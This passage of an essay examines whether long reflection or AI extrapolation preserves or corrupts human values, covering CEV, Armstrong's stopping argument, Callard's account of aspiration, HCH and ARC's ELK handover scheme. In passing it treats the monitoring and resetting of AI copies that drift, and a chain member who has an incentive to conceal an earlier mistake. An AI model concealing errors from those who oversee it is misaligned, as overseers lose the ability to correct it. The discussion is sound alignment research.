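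Lukas Gloor objected that the first Armstrong should not get to reject the seventh's values before hearing the arguments for them. He compared Armstrong to a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses rights to black people on the ground that women would be next. Gloor agreed that the seven steps were ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each step, not where they led. Armstrong thinks that if he learns a path he wants to follow ends with the destruction of all life, he has a reason to leave it, even if he can't say which step was wrong.

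Armstrong's more general argument, in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, does not depend on the story. Many processes of reflection end when the thinker no longer sees any need to change. This stopping rule depends only on the thinker's state at that moment, not on the starting values or how the thinker got there. Lotus-eaters, absorbed in a pleasure they don't want to leave, satisfy it. So do emulations that competition has driven to hand over so many of their own functions that nobody is left to object.

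He uses a game to illustrate how far such a process can go. Two players each start at 1,000,000 and take turns changing their numbers to anything from 0 to 1,000,000 until neither wants to change again. The player with the higher number receives that many euros, and the player with the strictly lower number receives that number plus two. Armstrong says greedy, short-sighted players will undercut each other until one is at 1 and the other at 0.

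With these payments, the players wouldn't keep lowering their numbers, because after the first drops to 999,999, the second receives 1,000,000 whether they stay put or drop to 999,998. The game works if both players receive the lower of the two numbers and whoever named it gets an extra two euros. The first player then receives 1,000,001 by dropping to 999,999, which leaves the second with 999,999. The second can raise that to 1,000,000 by dropping to 999,998. Every cut gains one euro for the player who makes it. They stop at 1 and 0, where they receive 2 euros in total instead of the 2,000,000 they had at the start, and neither can do better by moving.

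Repaired in this way, the game proves that a series of individually sensible steps can end somewhere terrible, and that an outcome can be stable without being good. It doesn't show that moral reflection contains any such steady pressure. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, also by Armstrong, suggests a possible source of it. Someone trying to make her morality consistent may struggle to reconcile preserving human cultures with protecting individual freedom. If she drops one of these values, the rest are consistent, so she has no reason to bring back the one she dropped.

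Even a small chance of losing a value adds up over time if nothing restores it. With a 1% chance of loss in each period, a value has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 periods, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. A commenter on the same essay cites the decline of honouring one's ancestors in the West as a real example. The practice is roughly consistent with people's other values, but it takes a lot of effort, and the ancestors don't object when people stop.

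### Acting only where the results agree

CEV's rule of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree would prevent some of this. A commenter on Armstrong's story applied the same idea to one person, keeping only what that person would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. Ending involuntary death would almost certainly pass this test, but destroying all life for the sake of rocks presumably would not, since few other versions of Armstrong would want it.

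The philosopher who doubts that Bob has a fixed plan accepts much of this. Very few of his own possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so both would be mistakes for him even if those selves disagree about much else. This agreement rules out many terrible outcomes, but it may not settle much about what to do with a universe.

Armstrong argues in the essay *CEV* that agreement becomes harder as extrapolation goes further. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, and their ideologies are a poor guide to which of them will be rude. Their ideologies matter more when they vote or give to charity. Ideology would matter most if each could redesign the universe, because one person's paradise would often be hell for the others. A defender of CEV replied in the discussion that extrapolation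 would mostly eliminate such abstract idealism, because it would be based on how people respond to concrete situations they live in. That may be true of how the Christian and the Marxist behave as neighbours, but someone would still have to make much larger decisions, such as what to do with the galaxies.

Armstrong's stopping argument also points to a weakness in agreement, since if reflection tends to pull everyone towards the same few endpoints, people will agree because of that pull. In the comments on his story, he imagines ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand endpoints, and says the process would clearly be flawed. Another commenter asks why, since most searches for a good answer have far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points. The commenter is right that a small number of endpoints doesn't by itself show a flaw. People may converge because they have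 worked out the correct answer, as when they start a multiplication with different guesses and reach the same product, or because the process has changed what they want, as when they take the same addictive drug.

### Error and drift together

In the model of thinking as repeated measurement, the person's true value *v* stayed fixed, and the square of her typical error after *n* periods was 100/n. Now suppose that *v* instead moves 0.5 points up or down at random in each period, independently of the other steps. The squares of independent steps add up, so the typical squared drift after *n* periods is 0.5² × n, or 0.25n.

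If she reports her values as they stand at the end, and misreads them by the usual amount, the expected squared distance between her report and her starting values is

100/n + 0.25n.

As she thinks for longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest at n = 20, where the two terms are equal.

| Periods of thought | From error (100/n) | From drift (0.25n) | Total | Typical distance from the start |
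|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 100.25 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 100.25 | 10.0 |

Thinking for 100 periods therefore leaves her answer as far off as thinking for 4, and 400 periods leaves it as far off as 1. At 10,000 periods, this formula gives a distance of 50, where the fixed-value model gave an error of 0.1. On a 100-point scale, a distance of 50 means her starting values have practically no influence on the answer.

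The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the right ones for a real person. The best stopping point depends on their ratio, the typical error in one period divided by the typical step. With steps of 0.05 instead of 0.5, she should think for 200 periods. With no steps at all, which is the special case the neutrality claim describes, she should never stop. Someone who thinks that claim is nearly true can accept the model and expect the steps to be tiny.

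Steady drift moves her values much further than random drift does. If every step goes the same way, as in Armstrong's story, the distance from drift is 0.5n and its square is 0.25n². The best stopping point is then about six periods, and after 100 periods she is about 50 points from where she began. Having many copies of her think separately would help only with random drift. In that case, the average report of 100 independent copies after 100 periods would typically be about half a point from her starting values. If all the copies drifted steadily in the same direction, their average would still be 50 points away, and they would agree with one another almost perfectly.

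The model also uses her starting values as the standard, so every departure from them counts as a loss, even one she would be glad of. If she began by caring too little about strangers and learned to care more, the formula would score this the same way as corruption. Armstrong's proposal to add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point has the same problem.

### Galaxy Joe

An adviser who is meant to be fully informed has a more basic problem, because a human brain can't hold all the facts about the universe. One solution is to give the adviser only some of them. A commenter on Armstrong's story pointed out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about other people, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make the same person care less. All two hundred stories could be true, so whoever selected the facts would partly determine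 the outcome.

The other solution is to enlarge the brain. The philosopher who described Bob and Suzy imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe can't explain why it is good, though he says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When the philosopher asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

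Suppose the philosopher can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe solemnly tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

By assumption, the philosopher would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but this doesn't settle whether he should trust that process. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious that a human brain is too small to appreciate, or he may have become an alien who started out as a human. Fred could check his adviser's claim about the diamond by opening box B, but the philosopher has no similar way to check galaxy Joe's view. More facts might not help either, because if a person can't work out from some facts what to want for its own sake, it is unclear why he could do so from all of them.

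He compares the case to that of an owner deciding whether to have a dog, Fido, put down. The owner would not think of consulting a galaxy-sized intelligence that had once been Fido, because having been Fido would give it very little authority over what was good for the dog. Humans may be different, because they sometimes want to understand more and become wiser, and as far as anyone knows dogs don't. But a person who wants to become wiser may have in mind something closer to Yudkowsky's extra week than to a brain the size of a galaxy. One commenter on LessWrong therefore suggests stopping much earlier, with something like a mind twice as smart as a human's that thinks for ten times as long with ten times as much information.

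In the discussion of *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Kaj Sotala replies that values can end up very far from present ones without ending up very bad. He values nature, literature, democracy and the human species, among other things, but would not mind if his descendants replaced them all with something he could not comprehend, as long as they were happy and did not suffer much. If there were a hundred dimensions of value and he cared about ten, he would not mind how far the other ninety drifted.

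When asked in what sense he has the other values at all, Sotala said that he wants to enjoy some of these things himself but doesn't need anyone else to enjoy them after he is gone. This is an ordinary attitude, like that of someone who loves opera but doesn't mind if nobody sings it in a thousand years.

Another comment in the exchange proposes measuring distance by its cost. If U scores worlds by one person's values and V by another's, then

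d(U, V) = (U's score when someone maximizes U) − (U's score when someone maximizes V).

Suppose Sotala would give 100 points to a future run according to his own values, and 95 to one run according to his descendants' values. The distance between their values is then only 5, even if the descendants have no literature or democracy. A successor who agreed with him about everything except suffering might be much further away.

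This is a better measure than counting points on a scale, but it only works if U is known, and the purpose of the extrapolation was to find U. Sotala can use it because he is already confident about what matters most to him. If nothing in galaxy Joe's machines is conscious, nobody there suffers, but nobody is happy either, so by Sotala's standard the puppies are tentatively better. The conclusion is tentative because galaxy Joe said only that "no" was the closest short answer, and the longer one might be too complex for a human to understand.

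## The view that some changes of value are growth

People who believe in growth think that many important changes of value are neither error correction nor value drift. For example, a man who has no opinion about Schubert might go to concerts and learn to love music. He had no mistaken opinion to correct, and he welcomes the change, so it would be strange to say that the concerts corrupted him. A model that counts every movement away from a person's starting values as a loss would count this change as one too, which seems odd.

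### Bill and the symphony

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) describes Bill, who has never much liked classical music but decides to try to appreciate it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys an annual subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relieve his stress or make him seem sophisticated, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but this would be unconvincing because he does not yet appreciate that value. Suppose he continues for ten years, and by then he would rather sell his car than give up his subscription.

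Bill has gained more than a belief. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that someone who values a thing believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving reasons to act, and feels that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and her friends would be mystified if she went to Germany to hear some. Bill's attitude to symphonies in his first year is much like hers to opera. By the tenth year he has all four attitudes.

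Callard calls this kind of change aspiration. A person works towards a value that she grasps only in part, and wants it for its own sake. Callard contrasts this with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. For example, Callard already cared about being a good guest, and she gave up being a vegetarian because she kept refusing the food her relatives in Hungary cooked. She also set out to enjoy the meat, since she thinks a good guest takes pleasure in what she is offered. Self-cultivation fits the neutrality claim because one value stays fixed and everything else adjusts to it. But Bill had no fixed value that gave him a reason to turn to symphonies.

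### A later self as the standard

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why philosophers tend to overlook this possibility. She adapts a dilemma that Galen Strawson used to attack moral responsibility. If Bill's love of music follows from values he already had, he has only worked out the consequences of being the person he was. If it doesn't, it came to him by accident or from outside, and he did not change himself. Anyone who treats every change of value as either a corrected error or corruption relies on much the same dilemma.

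Callard's solution is to make the later Bill the standard for the earlier one, reversing the usual assumption that the earlier Bill's values determine what the later Bill ought to be like. When Bill nods off during a slow movement in his first year, he fails by the standards of the listener he is trying to become, not by any value he fully holds at the time. This doesn't require the future to affect the past, because Bill's present desires can bring about the later listener in the ordinary way. The later listener is only the standard for judging whether those desires are succeeding.

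Callard says that Bill acts on a "proleptic" reason, part of which appeals to him now and part of which he will fully see only once he has changed. For example, he might promise himself chocolate for sitting through a whole symphony. If he wanted only the chocolate, he would take it and skip the music. But because he aspires to appreciate the music, he would refuse any shortcut that left him unable to do so.

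Callard also compares two boats. The planks of Theseus's ship rot one by one, and the crew replace each with a plank of the same shape, so the ship stays the same. The philosopher Otto Neurath imagined a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can never step off it, but they can turn a rowing boat into a warship. The neutrality claim implies that a reflecting mind is like Theseus's ship. Callard agrees that people can't step outside their own values to inspect them, but thinks they can still rebuild those values into something new.

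Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that such a change of value requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind, so he tried to make himself enjoy it. Running got easier, and he noticed new things in it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He thinks he had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and that these reasons changed and multiplied.

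His objection may well be right, but it is to Callard's theory of reasons and does little to support the neutrality claim. By his own account, he came to love running for its own sake after once detesting it. A defender of neutrality could answer that he was always the sort of person who would love running and had only lacked the experience. But Bill was probably also the sort of person who would have come to love chess, sailing or poker after ten years of practice. If everything he could have come to love was already among his values, he valued almost everything, and an AI could not use his values to decide what to do for him.

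### Choosing without knowing

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a difficulty for Bill's decision to begin. Some experiences change what a person prefers, and she cannot know beforehand what she will prefer afterwards. Having a child is the usual example. In Callard's summary, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that such a decision "straddles two discontinuous personalities", so any advice about it arbitrarily favours one of them.

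Made-up scores show the problem for Bill.

| How Bill spends the decade | Score by his preferences now | Score by his preferences after ten years of music |
|---|---|---|
| Present pursuits | 60 | 50 |
| Music | 40 | 90 |

Bill can't fill in the last column before he starts. An AI that could predict him accurately might be able to, which would remove his ignorance, but it would still have to decide how much each column counts. If the later preferences get a weight of *w* and the present ones get 1 − *w*, music is the better choice when

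40(1 − w) + 90w > 60(1 − w) + 50w,

which is true when *w* is more than one third. Neither set of preferences can settle what *w* should be without taking its own side.

Callard reports that Paul thinks such a choice might be rational if the person has a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that this preference would be just as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, and that it would give Bill no more reason to go to the symphony than to take up poker.

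Her own answer is that people rarely change in one leap. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, illustrates this with prospective parents, who imagine having children, spend time around them and try to learn what parenthood is like. They decide to go ahead in the middle of a longer change. Bill will likewise have heard 365 pieces by the end of his first year, so he will have some idea of what he is getting into, and he can stop.

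This makes his choice much less blind. But gradual change can also end terribly, as in Armstrong's story of the altruist who ends up destroying all life for the sake of rocks. Small steps give a person chances to turn back, but they help only if he can still see a reason to.

### Horror at the present

Bill's new love takes up his evenings but harms nobody. Moral growth can be more disruptive, because people may come to condemn what they used to do. Yudkowsky wants CEV to look far enough ahead to find normal practices that people would later realize, with horror, are crimes against humanity. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. He wants the rules to change now if people would predictably be horrified later.

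He also considers letting someone inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts, and asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been horrified by interracial marriage, he says, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Their horror would have been a very poor guide to whether the change was good.

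But a corrupted future would also horrify people now, and its inhabitants would look back on the present with equal disgust. Yudkowsky says that the future is guaranteed to shock us because things will get better, which assumes that the changes are growth. He doesn't rely entirely on this assumption. He suggests that a broad-minded "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and either allow it or stop it, and that distant future selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Similarly, an AI might stop Bill from smashing the family piano before he has learned to care about it, but it wouldn't book him a concert every night.

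If growth of this kind is real, thinking longer can change a person's values. After ten years, Bill wants things that did not follow from what he wanted at the start, and no mistake explains the difference. That isn't necessarily an objection to giving him the ten years, since he asked for the change, or at least for something like it. But supporters of an extrapolation proposal would then have to defend it as a way to help people become what they hope to become, which is much more ambitious than getting Fred his diamond.

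It also matters whether Bill lives through the decade himself. An AI might predict that he would come to love string quartets, and start playing them in his flat tomorrow. Bill doesn't have that taste yet, and would probably want the music stopped. Railton's version of the question is what the later Bill would want for the present one, and it gives a more sensible answer, such as a music class. Yudkowsky's plan to change the rules early carries the same risk. If an AI closed every school because in three hundred years people would be horrified by them, it would be imposing that conclusion on people who had not yet had the thoughts that led to it.

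### What a hypothetical self can settle

The philosopher who imagined galaxy Joe concludes that no hypothetical self can settle what he should value. Even if he would become a certain person under certain conditions, he still has to decide how to respond to that fact. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The philosopher answers that the friend is free to reject both that self and the procedure that produced it.

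He supports this by describing a circle. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and suppose she now has full information. To find out what she should do, she has to ask what she would do, but she would try to do what she should. She can't get the answer from her ideal self, because she already is her ideal self. At some point she has to make a choice that doesn't copy an earlier answer, and he thinks people partly create their values by making such choices. He expects these choices to be necessary throughout reflection as well as at the end.

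He still finds imaginary selves useful as advisers. He sometimes pictures a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much smarter than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. If the ghost founded a civilization that grew stranger and stranger, he would trust it less, and whether it had gone wrong would become more his decision than something he could discover.

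Yudkowsky is closer to this view than his talk of extrapolating moral growth suggests. He says CEV would have no moral authority and that people should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise, he warns, they may someday consult their extrapolated wishes for an answer and learn only that they know no other way to find one. Unlike the philosopher, though, he would let an AI act on its prediction of people's growth before they have grown.

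Callard disagrees with the philosopher more deeply, although both deny that Bill's present values settle the matter. She says the aspirant looks up to the self he is becoming and tries to understand it, rather than making or controlling it. On her account, Schubert was worth loving all along and Bill learned to hear why, so if he had given up after a year he would have missed something. The philosopher is exploring a view on which nothing has value independently of what people care about, so Bill made Schubert important to himself. This view fits the freedom Bill seems to have, but makes it harder to say what would make his choice better than a coin toss. The philosopher admits he has no worked-out answer, though he points out that people are not indifferent between the options in the way they would be between two identical bales of hay.

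### The brother who joined a sect

Suppose Bill's brother joins a sect the same week Bill buys his subscription. The brother takes classes, reads a page of the leader's writings every night and pays an annual fee. Ten years later he says that he has grown, and he means it as sincerely as Bill does. Almost any successful conversion or manipulation would lead a person to say this, so his approval after the fact is weak evidence that he has grown.

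Callard's description of aspirants fits the brother uncomfortably well, since a sect could train its members to do most of what she describes. She says aspirants lean on people who already love what they are trying to love. They do work they don't always enjoy and pretend, even to themselves, that they enjoy it. They steel themselves against the temptation to quit.

One reply is that growth has to be the person's own work. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers typically can't transform someone who does not take part, and that a change is a person's own when she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. This excludes brain surgery, or a drug that someone slips into Bill's coffee, but not the case of the brother, who took part enthusiastically and can give his reasons at length.

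*Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of Callard's book, has a stronger reply. Nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because there is no value there to learn. If the sect's teaching also has no value to learn, the brother only thought he was aspiring. This draws the distinction in the right place, but nobody can apply it without already knowing which pursuits are worthwhile. Designers wanted an extrapolation procedure because they didn't know this. Callard's essay on liberal education does not help, since she assumes that all the changes she discusses in it are for the better.

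Wolfson's (2024) criticism of Callard in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* suggests a better reply. Wolfson objects that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing they are pursuing, and that she emphasizes their ignorance over what they already understand. Wolfson thinks a learner has some acquaintance with the thing, and that this acquaintance motivates him. If so, Bill doesn't have to wait ten years to find out whether music is worth the effort. In his second year he might notice that the cellos have been answering the violins all along. He can play the passage to a friend who has no stake in his progress, and the friend can hear it too. Katsafanas could similarly point to what he had found in running. If all the brother can point to is the other members' warmth when he agrees with them, he has much less evidence that he has learned anything.

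The reply works for clear cases, but many cases are unclear. Sects can offer real friendship and purpose, and a learner can be honestly mistaken about what he has glimpsed. Wolfson also warns that an aspirant may be working towards an illusion.

The teacher's behaviour provides some further evidence. Callard says the best teacher she had would stop teaching a book once the teacher knew it too well to be curious about what others would say. The teacher often answered a student's remark with two words, "Another sentence", and Callard would find she had more to say. A recruiter, by contrast, already knows what he wants the brother to say. An AI that chose every argument Bill heard to steer him to a predetermined conclusion would be more like the recruiter, even if each argument were sound.

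Katsafanas notices that all of Callard's aspirants have someone to imitate. Before Bill starts, he can meet people who have loved music for forty years and see how it has changed them. Nobody has spent a thousand years reflecting, so the first person to try it could not meet anyone who had done it.

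## The view that the conditions of the thinking decide the outcome

Bill and his brother kept similar routines for ten years but turned out differently, largely because of who taught them and what those teachers wanted from them. Some people conclude from cases like this that it makes little sense to ask whether long thinking is safe for a person's values until someone says how the thinking will be arranged.

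This view makes the question one of design rather than human nature, which is encouraging because designers can change the conditions of the thinking. They have proposed quite a few safeguards, each of which handles some failures of reflection better than others.

### Spread, muddle and distance

CEV has its own safeguards. Yudkowsky would have the AI measure three things about an extrapolated wish before acting on it. He calls these measures ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

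Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. The AI may be able to predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much his wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would not want the banana once he had it but would be indignant if he didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible, as the philosopher found galaxy Joe's machines.

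All three reduce the AI's power to act on a wish, but its power to prevent things falls more slowly than its power to bring them about. Suppose humanity has a hundred possible futures and nobody can yet tell which is best. Forbidding one leaves ninety-nine, while bringing one about rules out the rest. If distant future selves are mistaken, an unnecessary veto therefore harms people much less than a mistaken command. CEV requires far more agreement before the AI steers towards a narrow goal than before it avoids a narrow danger. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

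When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. An AI that guessed would be choosing one of several possible futures for people and treating it as their wish. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. Where the uncertainty comes from decisions people have not made yet, the AI should keep their options open and wait.

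The rule about vetoes has a gap. If distant selves veto ninety-nine of a hundred possible futures, one at a time, they have in effect commanded the remaining one, so the AI would have to judge the vetoes together.

A more serious objection is that these measures mostly detect confusion, and a corrupted mind need not be confused. Armstrong's lotus-eaters predictably want to stay where they are and don't contradict themselves, so their spread and muddle are both low. Distance is more useful here, but it doesn't distinguish Bill from his brother. Both are at a medium distance, because ten years earlier each would have needed a long education before his later values seemed obvious to him.

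### Many people thinking briefly

Another approach is never to let anyone think for long. In 2016 Christiano described a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it had plenty of problems but knew of no better way to define a person's considered judgment precisely.

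Suppose someone asks Hugh how much weight strangers' interests deserve. He has an hour to think, and he may ask ten copies of himself one question each. Each copy also has an hour and may question ten more copies. Hugh might ask one copy for the best argument that strangers matter as much as family, and another what usually goes wrong for people who try to live that way. With five levels of copies below him, there are 111,111 Hughs, and their combined thinking time is nearly thirteen years. But nobody thinks for more than an hour, and every copy starts as the same well-rested man, so no single copy's values have time to drift far.

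All this may or may not amount to one man thinking for thirteen years. In a discussion of the scheme, a supporter said that it would if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would.

The copies have to pass on what they learn, or they could achieve no more than one Hugh could in an hour. A critic of schemes like this pointed out that one short-lived copy might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany and pass it to the others. Suppose each Hugh has one chance in 10,000 of producing a mistake that would persuade any other Hugh. Then 111,111 Hughs would produce about eleven such mistakes. A copy who receives one has the same mind as the copy who made it, and only an hour to find the flaw.

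One participant in that discussion hoped that short messages would be safe, because hardly any ordinary page of text could corrupt someone's values in an hour. The critic replied that someone with a model of the reader could search for a page that would. The system's answers are not ordinary text either, so using the system a second time would require a new argument that it is safe.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how institutions run by AI systems could keep to their original values for millions of years, so it aims for stability more than wisdom. It suggests that, besides resetting minds and informing several copies in different ways, such an institution could let some copies advise on how to inform the others, and have all the copies discuss an important decision and take a majority vote.

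How much a vote helps depends on the kind of mistakes the copies make. If 101 copies each have a 60% chance of getting a question right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if some quirk of Hugh's reduces each copy's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, far less often than a single copy would be.

The institution would also look for warning signs, such as a copy that endorses something less-informed copies strongly reject, or one whose thoughts show doubt about the institution's principles. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that operators could usually find and fix the cause. A very cautious institution could instead ban any reasoning that might shift its values, but this would halt progress in philosophy. The essay concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal source of drift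 it wanted to.

That may be right, but growth can produce the same warning signs as drift. An official in a slaveholding state who began to doubt slavery would show both signs, and his supervisors would reset him.

### Handing over one day at a time

Christiano later moved away from modelled humans in artificial surroundings. One reason he gave was that his 2012 definition relied on hypothetical humans very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. His larger concern was whether an AI could reason about such an abstract definition at all.

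The later scheme is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from his research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The title refers to the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Suppose researchers have solved that problem, so a woman can ask her AI what would happen to her over the next 24 hours if it locked her door tonight and what would happen if it didn't. She learns that in one case she gets dinner and in the other she misses a meal. She doesn't need a theory of the good to choose between these two versions of herself. The scheme builds on such choices:

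1. Among all the people she could defer to in the futures the AI is considering, she picks her favourite. This will usually be a version of herself from the near future, though she may choose someone wiser.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn.
3. It repeats this for a long time, and the people in the chain gradually come to understand things that she does not.
4. It chooses today's action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

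The AI cannot predict in any detail what the last person will think, but the report argues that the AI needs to know very little. It can keep people safe, gather resources that would be useful for almost any purpose, and wait for people to work out what they want.

Everyone in the chain lives an ordinary life in the real world. Ideally, Christiano would like none of them to be able to tell that they are part of a procedure. This would avoid the problem he had noticed in his first proposal, that the modelled person would realize the situation was hypothetical.

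A century of daily handovers requires about 36,500 choices, and small errors could accumulate. The report compares the chain to a bucket brigade and calls the risk essentially inevitable, because people already live this way. What they do today affects who they will be tomorrow, and they have to hope that their future selves will choose sensibly too. This is a fair defence of the scheme, but it makes the handovers only about as trustworthy as ordinary life, which falls well short of the neutrality claim. The report also acknowledges that it is not at all clear the process leads anywhere good.

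An adversary could also interfere in ways that nobody in the chain would notice. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for a man to watch. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can look back over his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

The proposed defence is for the AI to compare what the man would think after watching different advertisements. Beforehand, he had no strong preference about which to watch, and after almost all of them he would think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. The AI should therefore treat the one case in which he disagrees as suspect. This does not require anyone to understand how that advertisement persuaded him.

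The report then gives a counterexample to its own defence. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition, and slowly go mad in anything else. Most of the atmospheres an AI could imagine would then drive people mad, and averaging over them would make madness look like the correct result of reflection. The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. This presumption is sensible for air but harder to apply to an emulation, or to anyone with a thousand years to think, because no human is adapted to being emulated or to thinking for that long.

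The scheme also depends on what people want from their successors. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, one commenter worries about desires people have but would not want to have, such as a desire to hurt others to get ahead. A ruthless man might choose a successor who is just as ruthless. In the same discussion, someone working on the project says that the project's kind of alignment is no substitute for people deciding how to reflect, and that people should decide when and how AI takes part. This approach respects the ruthless man's choices without improving them.

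Christiano acknowledges another problem he does not know how to solve. A woman far along the chain may become wise enough to see that an early decision was a mistake. If she reports this, the AI will choose differently today and she will never exist, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

### Tying the result to the starting point

Armstrong worried that a process can wander a very long way before it satisfies a stopping rule. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties* he considers three remedies.

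His first suggestion is to penalize the process for moving too far from where it started. He admits that nobody can define present human values exactly, but thinks people can tell that some outcomes are further from those values than others. A mind that wants only paperclips is very far, one that wants only money is quite far, and a world where recognizable humans do recognizably human things is much closer.

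Armstrong's second remedy is to stop any agent involved in the process from steering it. For example, if an AI asks people questions to learn their values, it should be unable to gain by influencing their answers. He calls this a partial measure because values can still change at random when nobody steers them.

The third is to restrict the methods the AI may use, perhaps to relaxed conversation without coercion. He doubts this would work, because anyone who could define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" would already be closer to solving the original problem. Conversation between humans is also fairly safe only because they can't easily change each other's deepest values by talking, whereas a very powerful AI might be able to.

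The model of drift shows how much the first remedy could achieve. With random steps of 0.5 points, a woman's values were typically 50 points from where they began after 10,000 periods. Now suppose that in each period a pull first removes 10% of her distance from the start, and then the random step happens. If *x* is her distance, counted as negative when she is below her starting value,

xₙ₊₁ = 0.9xₙ ± 0.5.

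After many periods the typical distance settles at some value *s*. The steps are independent, so their squares add up, and *s*² must be the same before and after each period:

s² = 0.81s² + 0.25.

This gives s = √(0.25/0.19), or about 1.15 points. She stays about that close whether she thinks for a hundred periods or a million.

If every step is instead 0.5 points upwards, she stops where the pull cancels the step, which for a 10% pull is 5 points from the start. The table gives her eventual distance for other strengths of pull.

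| Pull per period | Random steps of 0.5 | Steady steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 1% | 3.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1 |

The last column shows how much growth the pull would block. Suppose the woman starts by giving strangers' interests a weight of 50, and good arguments would bring her to 80 without the pull. If they move her half a point per period, she would never get past 55 with a 10% pull. A 1% pull would let her reach 80, but it would also let a patient manipulator move her 30 points. The designers would have to know which arguments were good before they could choose a sensible strength for the pull.

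When a commenter objected that many people would like to reach the true morality even if it is far from present values, Armstrong replied that people today should be able to recognize a good destination as at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. He argued that if its supporters are right that it is good, tying it to present values should sacrifice little. This reply is strongest against destinations like the end of all life, and weaker against the kind of moral change that has already happened. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes tying the future to the values humanity holds in 2026, because if people end up with values almost everyone today would hate, some destructive ideology has probably taken over. The commenter also notes that earlier civilizations would have used this rule to preserve wives' obedience to their husbands, and says the idea needs work.

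It also matters how the penalty measures distance. Another participant in Armstrong's discussion points out that the outcome a set of values favors depends on the resources each option takes. Suppose some values favor filling the universe with simple pleasure instead of flourishing human lives. If a unit of pleasure takes a thousandth of the resources that a unit of flourishing does, those values may be very different from ours. If it takes a millionth, even values close to ours might favor the same outcome. A penalty based on how strange the resulting world looks could therefore apply to values that have hardly changed.

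### Company and the long reflection

Orthonormal's thousand emulations of Christiano would have one another for company, but they would all share his blind spots. A comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that what people call self-correction often comes from somebody else. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that one person in a room, or even a few hundred people from the same movement, would arrive at the right theory of ethics. On this account, moral progress happens because ideas spread through a large network of people who miss different things and point out one another's errors. The commenter also worries that if society hands much of its thinking to AIs, a few very prolific and rather uniform systems will dominate the network.

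The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want a whole civilization to do the reflecting. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a research agenda that describes a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which humanity works out what is ultimately of value. Humanity might do this before taking any huge and irreversible step, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has written of a reflection lasting centuries or more, and MacAskill of one lasting perhaps a million years.

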